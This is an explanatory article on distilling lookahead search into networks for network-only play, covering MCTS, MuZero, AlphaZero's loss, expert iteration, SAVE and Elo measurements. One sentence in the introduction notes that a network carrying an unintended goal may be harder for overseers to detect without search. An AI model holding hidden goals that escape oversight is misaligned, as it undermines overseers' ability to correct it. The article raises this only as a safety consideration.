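# Replacing lookahead search with learned value estimates at deployment

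## Policies, value functions and lookahead search

Lookahead search chooses between actions by working through what might follow from each. A chess program with search tries a move on an internal board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, before playing a move. Many of the strongest game programs of the past decade combine search with a neural network that has learned, from a very large number of practice games, to estimate how good a position is and which moves are worth trying. After training, an operator can easily run the same network with thousands of simulated continuations per move, a few dozen, or none. With none, the program chooses its move from the network's immediate estimate.

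Dropping the search saves a lot of computation, but it is less obvious how much this weakens the system's play or its handling of unfamiliar situations. It also raises a safety concern, because if training has left the network with an unintended goal, overseers may find that harder to notice without a search to inspect.

### Why an operator would drop the search

The plainest reason to replace search at deployment is that it takes far more computation than using the network alone. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without access to their rules, runs 800 simulations for each board-game move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this takes about 0.1 seconds. Each simulation calls the network about once, so the search needs some 800 network evaluations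 where the network alone needs one. For each board game, the team used 16 of Google's TPU chips to train the network and 1,000 to play the practice games with search. For each Atari game, with 50 simulations per move and a smaller model inside the search, they used 8 chips for training and 32 for playing. Developers do this computation once, but a deployed system that uses search must run it again for every decision.

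Search also takes time, and most of the world, unlike a chessboard, keeps changing while a program computes. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) ran planners in the style of AlphaZero (MuZero's predecessor, which is given the rules) on games that do not pause for the program. One pass through the policy network took about 2 milliseconds. On an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, 32 simulations took a whole frame of 111 milliseconds. More simulations produced better moves but delayed them, and in Snake the shortest of the four fixed search budgets scored best.

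Search also makes poor use of the chips that run neural networks. A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it does the same calculation on many inputs at once, but a standard tree search uses the result of one simulation to decide where to send the next. Ragan (2025), in *Array-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, names slow memory access and weak handling of branching as the obstacles. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, reordered the work so that positions reach the network in large batches. Their search from a single position often ran more than 40 times faster than AlphaZero-style search, but only about three times faster when there were many positions to search at once. Their tree also no longer adapts to what earlier simulations found. A good part of the present search time is therefore spent waiting, and engineers may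 yet remove much of it, but search would still need hundreds of evaluations instead of one.

### States, values and the equation that links them

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, defines the standard terms. A state *s* is the situation, such as a board position. An action *a* is a move. The reward is the number the environment returns after an action, such as points in a video game, or +1, 0 or −1 at the end of a game of chess. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A model predicts the next state and the reward after an action. It may be given, like the rules of chess, or learned.

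A policy π maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The state value V(*s*) is the total discounted reward to expect from *s* onward if π makes all the choices. The action value Q(*s*, *a*) is the total to expect if the first action is *a*, whatever π would have picked, and π takes over afterwards. One line connects them:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s′*)

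Here R is the immediate reward, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to the state *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose an action earns 2 points immediately, then leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. With γ at 0.9, its action value is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. If π always chooses *a* in *s*, the left-hand side is V(*s*), and the equation becomes the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of its successors.

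Most of this simplifies in chess and Go, where there is no reward before the end, γ is 1, and every move leads to exactly one position. The value of a move is therefore the value of the position it produces. On the player's own turn, a position is worth the maximum over the available moves. On the opponent's turn it is worth the minimum, because the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the player. Working backwards from finished games with these two rules would give exact values without a network, but the trees are far too large for that. A search has to stop somewhere and use a learned value at the position where it stops, which is called leaf evaluation.

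### A choice between two moves

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. A network gives values from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), always from the player's side.

| Move | Learned value after the move | Value after first reply | Value after second reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

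A program that compares the next positions plays A, since 0.60 is more than 0.55. If it looks one reply further, it plays B instead, because a competent opponent will answer A with the reply that leaves 0.30, while the best reply to B leaves 0.50.

Both programs use the same learned values. They choose differently because those values are inconsistent with each other. An accurate value function would have rated A at 0.30 before any search. Search reveals the inconsistency and uses the deeper estimate, which is usually sensible. But the deeper estimate can also be wrong, since a network that overrates captured pieces will overrate them at the leaves of the tree too. If A's true value is 0.65, then A was the better move and search led the program away from it.

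The search adds a model of which positions can follow which. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, AlphaZero's search also uses the real result, while MuZero's still uses the network's value estimate.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Trying every reply to every move soon becomes impossible, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree selectively, one simulation at a time. For each move in the tree, the program keeps a visit count N, an average value Q, and the probability the policy network assigned to the move.

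A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it selects the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* · π(*a* | *s*) · √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

N(*s*) is the total number of visits to moves at *s*. Schrittwieser and colleagues set *c* at 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that has little effect at ordinary visit counts (it adds about 0.04 after 800 visits). The first part of the formula favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second part is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. On the opponent's turns, the formula uses values from the opponent's point of view.

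The walk ends at a move that no earlier simulation has tried. The model produces the resulting position, and the program adds it to the tree as a new leaf. The network then returns a value for the leaf and a policy to guide later visits. Older forms of MCTS had no value network. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a version in which the program plays on from the leaf with a crude default policy and uses the resulting reward, running 10,000 simulations per move.

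Last comes the backup. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average takes in the new result:

Q ← (N · Q + G) / (N + 1)

In a board game, G is the value of the leaf. When there are rewards along the way, G is the discounted sum of those rewards plus the discounted value of the leaf.

In the example, the first simulation through A evaluates the position after A and sets the average, Q, to 0.60. The second reaches the reply worth 0.70 and raises Q to 0.65. The third reaches the reply worth 0.30, and Q falls to 0.53. Three simulations through B average 0.54, so B is already slightly ahead. From here on, the selection rule chooses replies from the opponent's side, so it sends most simulations into the opponent's stronger replies. If all of them go there and keep returning the same values, A averages 0.37 and B 0.51 after ten visits each. The average approaches the minimum slowly, but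 search of this type does converge on the minimax value (the result of strict maximising and minimising) in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

When the budget runs out, the program can play the move with the most visits or the move with the best average. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) lists both as common. Choosing by visits is arguably safer, since a high average over three visits may be luck. In practice games, where some variety helps, the program instead picks a move at random with probability proportional to N raised to the power 1/T, where N is the move's visit count and T is a "temperature". If two moves have 600 and 200 visits, their chances are 75% and 25% at T = 1 and 90% and 10% at T = 0.5. At T = 0.25, the leading move has almost 99%.

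There is a usable count after any number of simulations, so the operator can stop the search early or let it run on.

### Planning at decision time and planning in training

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of a model. Decision-time planning uses the model to choose the next action. The classic example is model-predictive control, which works out a sequence of actions from the current state. Background planning uses the model to improve a policy, which then chooses the actions. An early example is Dyna, an algorithm that generates simulated experience from a model and trains on it as though it were real.

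MuZero plans both at decision time and in the background. During training, the search picks the moves in practice games, and the policy network learns to reproduce the search's visit counts. If the operator then switches the search off, only the background planning is left, all of which happened before the system met the current situation. Hamrick and colleagues included this arrangement as one of their experimental variants, using search throughout training and drawing actions directly from the policy at test time.

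Dropping search at deployment has practical uses too. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a version of MuZero to decide how strongly to compress each frame of a video, using 200 simulations per decision. For the evaluation, they dropped the search and took the setting with the highest policy probability, because they wanted this step to be fast in practice. The better of their two agents still made videos that were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard controller's at equal quality.

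### From full search to the policy's first choice

Between a full search and no search there are several stopping points.

| Deployment | Work per decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | Hundreds of simulations or more | MuZero in board games: 800 |
| Reduced search | A few dozen simulations | Muppidi and colleagues: from 32 |
| Comparing next positions by value | One evaluation per legal move, no tree | Chess networks that predict state values |
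| Policy's first choice | One evaluation | Mandhane and colleagues |

The amount of search has no fixed upper limit. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives AlphaZero's speed as 80,000 positions per second in chess and 16,000 in Go, so a minute of search covers millions of chess positions. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation takes much less compute, searched 70 million per second. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero in Go with up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as it had in training.

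A system can also vary how much it searches from one decision to the next. In Muppidi and colleagues' system, the policy alone supplies an action in every frame while a search runs in the background, and a small additional network sets how many frames each search may take.

The release notes for *lc0 v0.32.0*, a version of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero, describe two modes that users can select. The "policyhead" mode plays the policy's top move, which is equivalent to searching a single position. The "valuehead" mode plays the move with the best value estimate.

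Comparing next positions by value still involves one step of lookahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a study of chess networks that play without tree search, describes a method that generates every position a legal move can reach, evaluates each one, and chooses the one that is worst for the opponent. This requires a model, though only the rules of chess, and applies the equation above once. A second network in the study predicts action values from the current position and a candidate move, so it doesn't need the next position. A third imitates a strong engine's choice of move and plays the move with the highest probability. The term "network-only play" covers all three, so when a program is said to play without search, it is worth checking which method it uses.

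The policy's first choice can be less short-sighted than a choice made by comparing next positions. In the example, comparing next positions gives A. A policy trained on searches that repeatedly reached the 0.30 reply could put its highest probability on B after a single evaluation, without generating any later position.

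## Amortized planning and how search is distilled into a network

A network that picks a move after a single evaluation relies on searches run during training. Researchers call this amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading the price of a machine over the years a company expects to use it. In amortized planning, training takes a lot of computation, which the operator recovers gradually by skipping the search at each later decision.

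### Solving each case afresh or learning the map

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. Direct optimization computes the best answer for each case as it arises, as tree search does. Amortized optimization fits a function from cases to answers, using a set of cases that already have good answers. Answering a new case then takes one evaluation of the function.

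If J(*s*, *a*) is the quality of answer *a* in case *s*, the two can be written like this:

Direct: answer(*s*) = argmaxₐ J(*s*, *a*), computed anew for every *s*

Amortized: θ̂ = argmin_θ Σᵢ D(*a*ᵢ, f(*s*ᵢ; θ)), computed once, after which answer(*s*) = f(*s*; θ̂)

Here the pairs (*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) are the solved cases, f is the network, θ is its weights, and D measures how far the network's answer is from the given one. In the amortized version, J affects the network only through the answers in the training set. At decision time, the network computes its answer without evaluating J.

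Millidge points out that with unlimited computing power, direct optimization would find the best answer, while amortized optimization would find the best possible prediction of the answer given the solved cases. If those cases contain mediocre answers, a network that learns them perfectly will give mediocre answers too.

The term "amortized" comes from statistical inference, which estimates how probable something unobserved is, given some observations. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, note that most inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, had already proposed doing much of the computation in advance, so that an algorithm could answer a wide range of later questions quickly.

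Gershman and Goodman tested whether people reuse inferences in this way. They showed 146 people a chain of command in which an officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects, and 0.3 otherwise, and asked them to guess who had defected. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it weakly predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28), but this relation disappeared when the easier question came last. In a second experiment, people who had seen the easier question first also answered the harder one faster. They probably reused a stored intermediate result. A network reuses earlier work more loosely, because it must also give answers for cases that nobody has solved.

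### When training pays for itself

The number of decisions after which amortization becomes the cheaper option is

N = training cost / (cost of one search − cost of one network evaluation)

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero's chess training used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to generate self-play games, and that a search of 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds. Generating the games therefore took 162 million chip-seconds. If one chip ran each search, that is roughly the compute of 4 billion searches, so an operator who skipped the search at deployment would recover the training compute after about 4 billion moves. The 44 million training games contained roughly the same number of moves, because nearly all of the training compute went to searches of this size.

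For AlphaZero, though, this is arguably the wrong comparison. Its search also needs the trained network, so the operator pays for training either way, and dropping the search saves money from the first move. The formula is useful when the search would work without training and someone has to decide whether to train a network. It also leaves out the amortization gap, because it assumes the two answers are equally good.

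### What counts as amortized planning

Storing answers in a table is an older way to reuse computation. Conventional chess engines such as Stockfish use an endgame tablebase, which holds the optimal move for every position with six pieces or fewer, and for some with seven. Its builders worked backwards from positions where the game is over. The table is exact but has no answer for positions outside its range. A distilled network gives an answer for any position, including ones no search has examined, but that answer may be wrong.

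Training a network to imitate people is closer to distilling search. An early version of the Go program AlphaGo started from a network trained to predict expert moves from 30 million human positions. Human experts look ahead, so in a loose sense such a network has distilled planning too. But nobody can rerun the experts on a new position at will or give them ten times as long to think, so the gap between the network and its teachers is hard to measure.

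Millidge also counts reinforcement learning without search as amortized optimization. Q-learning, for example, adjusts a network's action values after each real step, using the reward and the network's own estimate for the next state. The trained network is fast, but it is not amortized planning in the sense used here because it did not learn from a planner's output. It may still look identical from the outside to a network that did. The chess networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* do qualify, since they learned from the output of an engine that searches.

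*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes one hybrid, a network whose internal steps follow those of a tree search. Training amortizes the design of the search by teaching the network where to look and how to combine the results, but the network still has to simulate future positions with a model at every decision.

### A teacher too slow to play

The simplest kind of distillation runs in one direction, from a finished search to a network. *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on seven Atari games. The teacher was a tree search that used the game emulator as its model and had no network. For most of the games, it simulated 10,000 sequences per decision, each up to 300 steps long. Each decision took seconds, too slow for real-time play at 60 frames per second. The student was a small image-processing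 network that took the last four screen frames and chose an action in a ten-thousandth of a second.

The search played each game 800 times, which took a few days per game. One student network learned to predict the action the search chose, and another learned to predict the search's value estimate for every action. For a third student, the search played only the first 200 times. The partly trained student then played three more batches of 200, while the search selected an action for every position the student reached. The student was retrained on these selections after each batch.

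The table gives average scores. DQN, the best real-time player at the time, had learned by Q-learning without any search. The students and DQN occasionally took random actions during the test, except in the column marked otherwise.

| Game | Search | Student of chosen actions | Student with own-play batches | Same, no random actions | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 5,702 | 4,092 |
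| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 215 | 380 | 168 |
| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 601 | 741 | 470 |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 20,025 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 2,995 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 670 | 692 | 581 |

Without the random actions, the third student reached at least 79% of the search's score in six games, and in Q\*bert it slightly outscored the search. In Space Invaders it reached only 29%. The student trained on numerical estimates was usually the weakest of the three, scoring 2,405 in Beam Rider and 1,024 in Seaquest, though in Q\*bert it beat the student trained on chosen actions.

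This search worked without training, so the break-even formula applies unchanged. Generating the training data took as much compute as playing 800 games with the search, so the student starts to save compute overall soon after its 800th game. But Guo and colleagues mainly wanted speed, because the search could not have played in real time with any amount of compute.

### Expert iteration

In this arrangement the student can never learn more than a fixed teacher has to offer. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, by Anthony, Tian and Barber, removes the limit by letting the student improve the teacher. They call the method expert iteration, with the search as the "expert" and the network as the "apprentice". It repeats four steps:

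1. The current network plays against itself, which supplies positions.
2. A tree search, guided by that network, analyses each position.
3. A new network trains to reproduce the search's conclusions.
4. The new network becomes the guide for the next round of searches.

They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. They first compared training the network to copy the search's final move with training it to copy the share of visits each move received. After 100,000 training positions, the two networks failed to predict the search's move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time). But the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against the other. When two moves are almost equally good, visit shares barely penalise the network for preferring the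 wrong one, so training can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

After three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. That search was fairly weak, however, since it had no value network and evaluated each leaf by random play. Training a network on many such noisy evaluations may average out some of the noise.

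The trained network then guided the search. At 10,000 simulations, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, although the network calls made it half as fast. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the same unguided opponent. Later networks playing without search comfortably beat the full searches from earlier in training. The final search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations.

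The gain from repetition is easiest to see with an exact table of values in place of the network. The first round searches one step ahead from every state and stores the improved values in a new table. The second round does the same using the new table, so its values equal those of a two-step search over the original table. After *k* rounds, the values equal those of a *k*-step search, though no single search went deeper than one step. A network stores the values only approximately, so each round also introduces some error.

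### AlphaZero's loss, term by term

AlphaZero uses the same loop with one network for both the policy and the value. The program plays both sides of each practice game with search. For every position it records the visit shares π̂, and when the game is over it adds the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1. The network outputs move probabilities π and an expected result *v*, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

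loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ π̂(*a*) log π(*a*) + *k* ‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value estimate *v*. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. One game is weak evidence of a position's value, but over many similar positions the squared error is smallest when *v* equals the average result.

The second term, the cross-entropy, trains the policy. Suppose the network gave moves A and B from the earlier example 60% and 40%, and the search then spent 200 visits on A and 600 on B. The targets are 25% and 75%, and the term is 0.81. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network matched the targets. Each training step therefore shifts some probability from A to B. The network learns from the search's discovery of the 0.30 reply in this way, although the reply itself is not in the target.

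The third term is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from memorising individual positions.

The results *z* come from games in which both sides searched, so *v* estimates how well a *searching* player will do from the position. If the operator turns search off, *v* still describes that stronger player rather than the network playing alone. Anthony, Tian and Barber trained their value network on games between networks without search, mainly because those games took less compute. Their estimates therefore describe network-only play more directly.

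### What changes when the model is learned

MuZero, developed by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns a substitute for the rules that AlphaZero is given. It uses three functions. A representation function turns the observations into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes an internal state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A prediction function turns an internal state into a policy and a value. The search runs entirely on internal states, and training does not require them to resemble the board or the screen.

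For training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds the first observation to the representation function, and then applies the dynamics function to the actions that were really played, for *K* = 5 steps. The loss adds up the errors along the way:

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + *c* ‖θ‖², for *k* = 0 to *K*

The policy target at each step is again the search's visit shares at that step. The reward target is the observed reward. In board games, the value target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. Atari games can last very long, so their value target is the sum of the next *n* discounted rewards plus the discounted value that the search assigned to the state *n* steps later. The value function thus learns partly from the search's estimates, and any systematic error in them can pass into the next round of training.

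A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches positions from old games again with the latest network, which gives better targets without new play. With 200 million frames per Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier method that used no search.

When MuZero runs without search, it uses only its representation and prediction functions. It never calls the dynamics function, although that function helped shape the internal state during training.

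### Training on the search's values

Visit counts are good training targets when the search is large, but they can be misleading when it runs few simulations. Suppose there are 100 actions and 95 of them end the game at once. A search that tries ten different actions at random misses all five safe ones 58% of the time. All its visits then go to bad actions, and a policy trained on those visit counts becomes more likely to try the same actions again.

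Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, built an environment very much like this to test their alternative, SAVE. In SAVE the network learns action values. The search starts from these values, treats each as if it were the result of one earlier visit, and improves them. The network then trains on the improved values, so a search that finds only bad actions still teaches it that they are bad. The new loss term converts both sets of values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's share proportional to *e* raised to its value, and compares them:

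amortization loss = − Σₐ softmax(Q_search)(*a*) · log softmax(Q_network)(*a*)

SAVE's full loss is a weighted sum of this term and an ordinary Q-learning term based on real experience. In the test environment, SAVE solved the task much more reliably than an AlphaZero-style method at small search budgets, and both were reliable at large ones.

In the experiments without the amortization loss, the search chose the actions and the network learned only from what happened next. If the network overrates an action and the search finds the problem, the program takes a different action and never gets the experience that would correct the network. The program behaves well with search, but the error remains in the network. When Hamrick and colleagues turned the search off in a set of block-building tasks, the performance of these agents fell dramatically, while agents trained with the amortization loss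 did much better. Good behaviour with search is therefore weak evidence about the network alone, unless training has passed the search's corrections on to it.

The form of the loss also matters. SAVE's network did worse when trained to match the search's values exactly, by squared error, than when trained to match their relative sizes. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that estimates from ten simulations are too noisy to copy exactly, and that learning exact values for poor actions wastes the network's capacity. This fits the weak results Guo and colleagues got from a network trained on numerical estimates. All the SAVE experiments used a perfect model of the environment, so they don't show how well SAVE works when the search's values also contain model errors.

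### Tree search as a policy improvement step

Engineers designed AlphaZero's selection formula by hand, and it was not obvious why visit counts should be a good thing to train on. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Let *q*(*a*) be the search's current value for move *a*, and π the network's policy. The problem is to find the probabilities *y* that maximise

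Σₐ *q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − λ · KL(π, *y*), with λ = *c* √N / (|A| + N)

The first part rewards putting probability on moves with high values. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's policy. KL(π, *y*) is the sum of π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/*y*(*a*)) over the moves, and it is zero when the two policies agree. N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of moves. The weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the network's opinion counts for less as the search goes on. The solution is

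π̄(*a*) = λ π(*a*) / (α − *q*(*a*))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the two-move example, A averaged 0.37 and B 0.51 after ten visits each. Suppose the network's policy gives A 60% and B 40%, and *c* is 1.25. At 20 simulations, λ is 0.25 and the solution puts 54% on B. If the values stayed the same up to 800 simulations, λ would fall to 0.044 and B's share would rise to 84%.

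The proof first shows that the selection formula always picks the move whose extra visit would raise this objective fastest. It then shows that the picked move never has more than its share of visits under π̄. If π̄ were fixed, no move's visit share would differ from its target by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 30 legal moves, that is 0.03 after 800 simulations and 0.36 after 50, which is a very weak guarantee. In a real search, π̄ shifts as the values change with every simulation, so the bound does not strictly apply.

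Grill and colleagues then replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, π̄, in a scaled-down MuZero. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman with five simulations per move, the new version scored much higher than the original, and most of the gain came from using π̄ as the training target. With only five visits, the shares can change only in coarse steps, and a network trained on them learns equally coarse probabilities. From about 24 simulations per move, the two versions performed similarly.

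The result explains why the loop tends to improve the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a given step will. If the search's values *q* are wrong, the solution is an improvement only as measured by those values.

### Where the gap comes from

A distilled network falls short of perfect play because the search it learned from is imperfect and because the network does not fully reproduce the search. The second shortfall is the amortization gap. If move A is better but the search picks B, a network that perfectly imitates the search also picks B, and more training data of the same kind will not help. The search's errors in training can also widen the amortization gap when the search at deployment would have been larger than the one used in training. AlphaZero's training labels came from searches of 800 simulations each, far fewer than it ran for each move in a match.

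The student may also have less information than the teacher. Guo and colleagues' search had access to the emulator's memory, including the random seed that determines what happens next, while the network received only four greyscale images. No network can reproduce the search's choice when the right action depends on something that isn't on the screen. This might account for part of the large loss in Space Invaders, though the researchers did not measure its effect separately.

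Limited capacity and too little data are common problems in machine learning. A small network gives similar outputs for some positions that the search would evaluate differently. With little data, even a large network is unreliable on kinds of positions for which it has few examples. The first Hex network failed to match the search's move 47% of the time after training on 100,000 positions. More data and a bigger network reduce both problems.

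A different kind of limit is that a standard network performs the same number of steps for every position, whether it is trivial or contains a trap fifteen moves deep. A search can run longer on the harder position. A bigger network performs more steps, but it performs them on trivial positions too, and an operator with time to spare can't make the trained network compute for longer.

Drift is perhaps the least obvious source of error. A student trained on the teacher's games has seen only positions that the teacher reaches. Eventually it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made and reaches an unfamiliar position, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a student has a 1% chance per move of leaving familiar positions and never returns to them. In a 40-move game, it will on average spend about 7 moves in unfamiliar positions. If it always recovered at once, the figure would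 be 0.4. For small error rates, the number of moves spent in unfamiliar positions without recovery grows with the square of the game's length.

The standard remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The student plays, the teacher labels the positions the student reaches, and these join the training set for the next round. Guo and colleagues trained their third student with a special case of this method, using the same number of games as for the first, so the two are fairly comparable. The third student scored 23% higher than the first in Breakout, 19% higher in Seaquest and 14% higher in Q\*bert, and the same in Space Invaders. In Hex, three rounds of DAgger added 120 Elo points but also quadrupled the data, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the choice of positions.

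Expert iteration, like DAgger, trains the network on positions from its own play. AlphaZero does this only in part, because its practice games follow the search's choices. A position that arises only after a blunder by the network playing without search may never come up, though random variation in move choice and noise added at the root of the search widen the range somewhat. DAgger also needs a teacher that can label any position on request. It covers the states that the student's own mistakes lead to, but does not protect against changes in the environment after training.

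### Simple rules, complicated values

In some problems, a small network can represent the rules but not the values. For example, suppose a number *x* between 0 and 1 doubles at each step if it is below one half, and otherwise becomes 2 − 2*x*. After ten steps, the player receives the final number as a reward. The graph of the rule has two straight segments. The value of the starting number is the result of applying the rule ten times, and its graph is a zigzag with 1,024 segments. If the reward comes after twenty steps instead, the graph has more than a million.

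A network with a single layer of standard (ReLU) units needs about one unit per segment, or over a million for the twenty-step game. A network with twenty layers of two units each can compute the value exactly by applying the rule once per layer, just as a search would apply it twenty times. The shallow network lacks these sequential steps, and making up for them with width takes far more units.

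In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong and colleagues (2019) constructed decision problems and proved that no network of constant depth and polynomial width can approximate their optimal action values or optimal policies. Polynomial width may grow as a fixed power of the planning horizon, but not exponentially. The restriction to constant depth is essential because, as Dong and colleagues note, a network with as many layers as the horizon has steps can represent the action values by imitating repeated applications of the Bellman equation.

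Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-Based, Policy-Based, and Value-Based Reinforcement Learning via the Lens of Representation Complexity*, reached a similar conclusion through complexity theory. In one kind of game, the position is a list of logical conditions, and the player sets variables to true or false one at a time and wins if all the conditions hold at the end. Checking the conditions is easy, but the value of the starting position depends on whether any assignment satisfies them all. Deciding that is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. Constant-depth networks of polynomial size can represent the rules of these games but, if a standard conjecture about the limits of shallow circuits is true, cannot represent the optimal policy or value. In a second family of problems, the rules and the optimal policy are both simple and only the value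 is hard, so distilling the policy would be much easier than distilling the value.

These are worst-case results about problems chosen to be difficult, and they concern what a network can represent, not what it will learn in training. They also don't show that search would do well, since tree search also fails on a puzzle with a very large number of combinations. Dong and colleagues report finding no practical environment in which a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal action values. The rules can even be more complicated than the values. In a driving game with drifting clouds and a moving crowd, predicting the next frame is hard, but the value of steering left may depend on little more than where the road goes.

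## How much playing strength is lost without search

Theory leaves open how much a practical program loses when it plays without search. Researchers have measured this mainly in board games, by entering the same network in tournaments with and without search. They report the results as Elo ratings, which predict scores. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the expected score per game is

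E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. Every further 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every player in a tournament changes no prediction. Ratings from separate tournaments are therefore comparable only if the tournaments share some players, and then only roughly. The formula also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of strength. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where the ratings are uninformative, because each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

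### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules by playing itself with search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament that included both the trained program, with five seconds of thinking time per move, and its network alone. Without search, the network played whichever move had the highest probability. The program reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

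The formula converts that gap of 2,130 points to odds of about 200,000 to one. Nobody could check those odds by playing the two against each other, so the estimate relies on programs of intermediate strength, such as AlphaGo Lee (3,739), which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master (4,858). Errors can add up from one comparison to the next, but the comparison between the two strongest programs seems sound. The ratings predicted that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against AlphaGo Master, and in a separate match with more thinking time it won 89 games out of 100.

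AlphaGo Zero's network was still a good player without search. With one evaluation per move, it had an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 and ran its search on 176 GPUs.

### ChessBench

The most detailed measurements come from chess. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a Google DeepMind team took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion action values, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. The team published them as the ChessBench dataset.

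The researchers converted Stockfish's scores into winning chances between 0% and 100% and divided that range into 128 equal bins. They then trained transformers (the type of network used in language models) to predict the right bin for a given position and move. The three networks had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. To play, a network evaluates each legal move and picks the one with the highest expected winning chance. Memorisation explains little of the result, since almost every game soon reaches a new position, and only 1.3% of the test puzzles started from a position in the training set.

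The team then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They set the 270M network's rating at 2,299, its rating against bots on Lichess, and rated the other players relative to it.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
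| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| 270M network | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |

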